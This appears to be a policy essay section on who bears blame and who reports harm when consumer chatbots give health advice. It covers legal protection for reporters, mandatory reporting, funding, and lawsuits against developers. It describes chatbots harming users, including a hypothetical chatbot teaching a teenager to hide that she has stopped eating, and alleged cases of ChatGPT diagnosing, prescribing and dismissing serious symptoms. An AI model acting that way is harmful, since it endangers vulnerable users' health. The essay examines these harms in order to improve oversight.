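In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its maker, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her examples was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the autopilot had abruptly left them with a confusing situation that they had little practice in handling.

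Doctors expect something similar. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist imagines a colleague trusting a machine's judgement about a patient, who then dies by suicide, and concludes, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." Other physicians in the interviews weren't sure whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls it a "legal fiction" that AI only advises, because clinicians are very unlikely to catch most of its errors in daily practice. For example, the dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues often gave up a correct answer when the AI's citations seemed to support a wrong one.

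Some legislators have proposed writing this arrangement into law. Shumate and colleagues describe a North Carolina bill that would protect developers entirely and make clinicians solely liable. An Oklahoma bill would require developers to record each time a clinician overrode the AI, and a patient's lawyer could use those records as evidence against the clinician.

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies technology policy, raised a broader objection after examining 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them. He proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it.

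Elish's objection applies more to gatekeepers than to people who report harm. A therapist in Illinois who signs off on a treatment plan that AI helped write is an obvious person to blame. A pharmacist who hears about a conversation afterwards has approved nothing, but she could still get some of the blame if a lawyer later asked why she heard about a dangerous taper and told nobody.

Green's objection applies to both. Health agencies already tell people to check a chatbot's answers with a professional, and developers give similar advice. If governments also announced that pharmacists and teachers were "overseeing" chatbots, developers could easily cite that oversight to resist calls for pre-release testing. By Green's standard, the evidence doesn't justify that announcement, because most users don't tell professionals about their chatbots and professionals report few of the harms they recognise.

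### Ways to protect the people who report

The simplest protection is to keep reporting to the register voluntary and state in law that nobody becomes liable for a chatbot's advice by reporting it, or liable for failing to report it. A pharmacist would still owe her customer ordinary care, which might mean phoning the doctor about a dangerous plan to taper off a drug.

The law can also keep reports out of court. In most private lawsuits, US law bars the use of a medical device report that a hospital or doctor sent to the FDA, unless the sender knew it was false. Pilots get similar protection. NASA collects their safety reports and removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A chatbot register would probably need its own law to offer such protection, since the FDA rule covers devices.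 A patient could still sue over bad care using the medical record.

Contracts can help when an institution buys the product. The UK's National Commission wants manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out in their contracts who controls which risks, partly so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support, according to HTN. A school's contract could likewise require the supplier to investigate every report within, say, a week and tell staff the result.

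But a pharmacist has no contract with OpenAI, and her customer's only contract is the terms of use. For consumer chatbots, the developer's duties have to come from legislation or the courts. *Beyond Automation* argues that responsibility can be divided without being lost. Here, that could mean the developer answers for the chatbot's advice and the pharmacist for how she treats her customer.

### Three people with the same transcript

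Suppose a 16-year-old girl in the United States shows an adult a long conversation in which a chatbot taught her how to hide that she has stopped eating. Whether the adult is a therapist, a teacher or a librarian determines what they can do with the conversation.

A therapist can use the conversation in treatment. Federal health privacy rules also let her report medical details without permission to a public health authority such as the FDA, or to a company about an FDA-regulated product. Most general-purpose chatbots aren't regulated by the FDA, so a report to the developer would need permission, often from a parent, or would have to leave out anything that identifies the girl. The standard checklist of identifying details to remove includes dates more exact than the year, but the developer needs the date to work out which model was running. Illinois's mental health confidentiality law also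 covers what the girl tells her therapist and the records the therapist keeps.

A teacher can take the conversation to the school counsellor and must contact child protection if it suggests abuse. The developer learns nothing from either step. If the school keeps a copy, it probably becomes an education record, which parents have a right to see. That could be a serious problem if the girl also wrote about her father's drinking. The school would normally need a parent's written consent to send the developer an identifiable copy. In an emergency, the school can share information with people who need it to protect her, but they would rarely include a chatbot company.

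The librarian has the least paperwork and the fewest options. He keeps no file on the girl, and his profession's tradition of confidentiality is a good reason not to start one. Some states require every adult to report suspected child abuse, but a chatbot's advice about food isn't abuse by a parent. He can help her find an eating disorder helpline and encourage her to talk to a doctor. If she seems to be in immediate danger, he should call for help, regardless of the library's privacy policy on reading habits.

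Removing the girl's name wouldn't do much to protect her. A long conversation may mention her school, her friends and her brother's football team, and the chatbot often repeats these details in its replies. It would be better for the adult to ask the girl whether she wants to report the conversation herself, and sit with her if she does. She can then choose what to send, and the developer gets the exact date and model.

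### When reporting is compulsory

A legal duty would produce more reports, and child protection data give some idea of how many would be confirmed. In 2009, Western Australia began requiring doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police to report suspected child sexual abuse. Ben Mathews and colleagues compared the three years before the law with the four years after. Reports from these professions rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, and the number that investigators confirmed rose from 160 to 327.

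The share of reports that were confirmed fell from 24% to 13%, but investigators identified twice as many abused children. The state received about eleven extra reports for each extra confirmed case, which many people would consider worthwhile, but it also needed the staff to deal with them. In the first two years, investigators looked into a smaller share of the reports, and that share took time to recover.

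Unconfirmed reports about a chatbot do less damage than ones about a parent, because no social worker visits the family, but they can still hide a real problem. In the earlier example of a register, delusions made up 3% of the 1,000 reports on product A and 1% of the 5,000 reports on other chatbots, giving a proportional reporting ratio of 3. Suppose a new duty led worried teachers to send in 3,000 reports of low mood, all about product A because it's the chatbot their pupils use most. Delusions would then make up 0.75% of the reports on A. The ratio would fall from 3 to 0.75 and the signal would disappear, even though the number of delusion reports hadn't changed.

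Teachers who feared a penalty would have a strong reason to send such reports. Pupils who knew about the duty might also confide in them less. A duty may not solve under-reporting either. France requires doctors and pharmacists to report suspected drug reactions, yet most reactions there still go unreported. It makes more sense to follow the UK and US approach to medicines, in which reporting is voluntary for individual professionals and compulsory for companies. Developers have the logs and the staff, and there are far fewer of them than teachers.

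### Time, money and people with nobody to ask

Asking about chatbots takes more time than reporting harm. If a pharmacy serves 150 customers a day and staff spend 30 seconds asking each one about chatbots, the questions take 75 minutes a day. If staff ask only the ten customers who are starting a high-risk drug or have missed a refill, the questions take five minutes a day. A pharmacist who files one 20-minute report a month spends four hours a year on reports.

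Paying professionals for the time they spend talking to people about chatbots is more promising than paying them for each report, which would reward weak reports. England's health service already pays pharmacies to talk to people who have just started certain long-term medicines, and a question about chatbots would fit easily into that conversation. Teachers and librarians have no equivalent fee, so their employers would need to give them time. Drug companies pay fees that help to fund medicines regulators, and a similar levy on chatbot developers could cover the register and some of the professionals' time. The levy would have to go through a public body, because a pharmacist paid directly by OpenAI would have a financial reason to be lenient with the company.

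Even a well-funded scheme would miss people who have no professional to talk to. Aldhalimi cites an estimate that about 40% of US adolescents who need mental health care receive no treatment. These teenagers have the most to lose from a rule that allows AI support only through a therapist. Etkin and Joralemon accept that people who can't see a doctor may get information from a chatbot that they wouldn't get otherwise.

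US poison centres could reach some people without a doctor. The centres answer calls from anyone, free and at any hour, and already record each case in a national database. Staff could also ask whether the caller had followed a chatbot's advice. This would catch overdoses and dangerous mixtures, but it wouldn't help someone who has slowly come to depend on a chatbot for company. That person may have no safeguards except the chatbot's own.

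### Suing the developer

Injured users and their families have started to sue instead. *AI in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a suit that Scott Winters, a former pastor, filed against OpenAI in July 2026. Winters alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, wrote him a recovery plan, and repeatedly told him that symptoms such as groin tenderness weren't serious. In July 2025 he had a nearly fatal blood clot in the lungs, which his doctors attributed to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice. OpenAI says its chatbot isn't intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

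Similar suits followed in the autumn. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses before he went into hospital with mental health problems (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026). Wan's parents accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

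Unlike a pharmacist's report, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over logs and internal documents, pay compensation, and change the product. Winters wants ChatGPT to end conversations automatically in medical emergencies and to refuse all diagnosis and treatment. He also wants OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o and pause its health service until independent auditors have checked it. Refusing every question about treatment would go too far, because some users have nobody else to ask.

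Courts are also slow, and they see very few of the people who are harmed. ArentFox Schiff counts more than 24 suits against chatbot developers in the 18 months to mid-2026. Few lawyers would take the case of the man with two nosebleeds. The law is unsettled too. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead, but the case settled in January 2026 before an appeal court could review the ruling. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* says that courts haven't adopted a general theory of what AI developers owe their users, and that plaintiffs still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many states had introduced bills on liability for AI harm in 2026, but none had passed by the time of its review.

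Reports from professionals could make lawsuits more effective, because many of these cases depend partly on whether the company knew about the danger. Winters's complaint relies on OpenAI's published warning about users becoming too dependent on the model. A dated letter from a pharmacist about the same fault would be better evidence, if the law protecting her report lets a court use it against the developer. Because such letters could appear in court, a developer has good reason to act on them, but also a reason to make them hard to send. Developers should therefore be required to accept and record outside reports.
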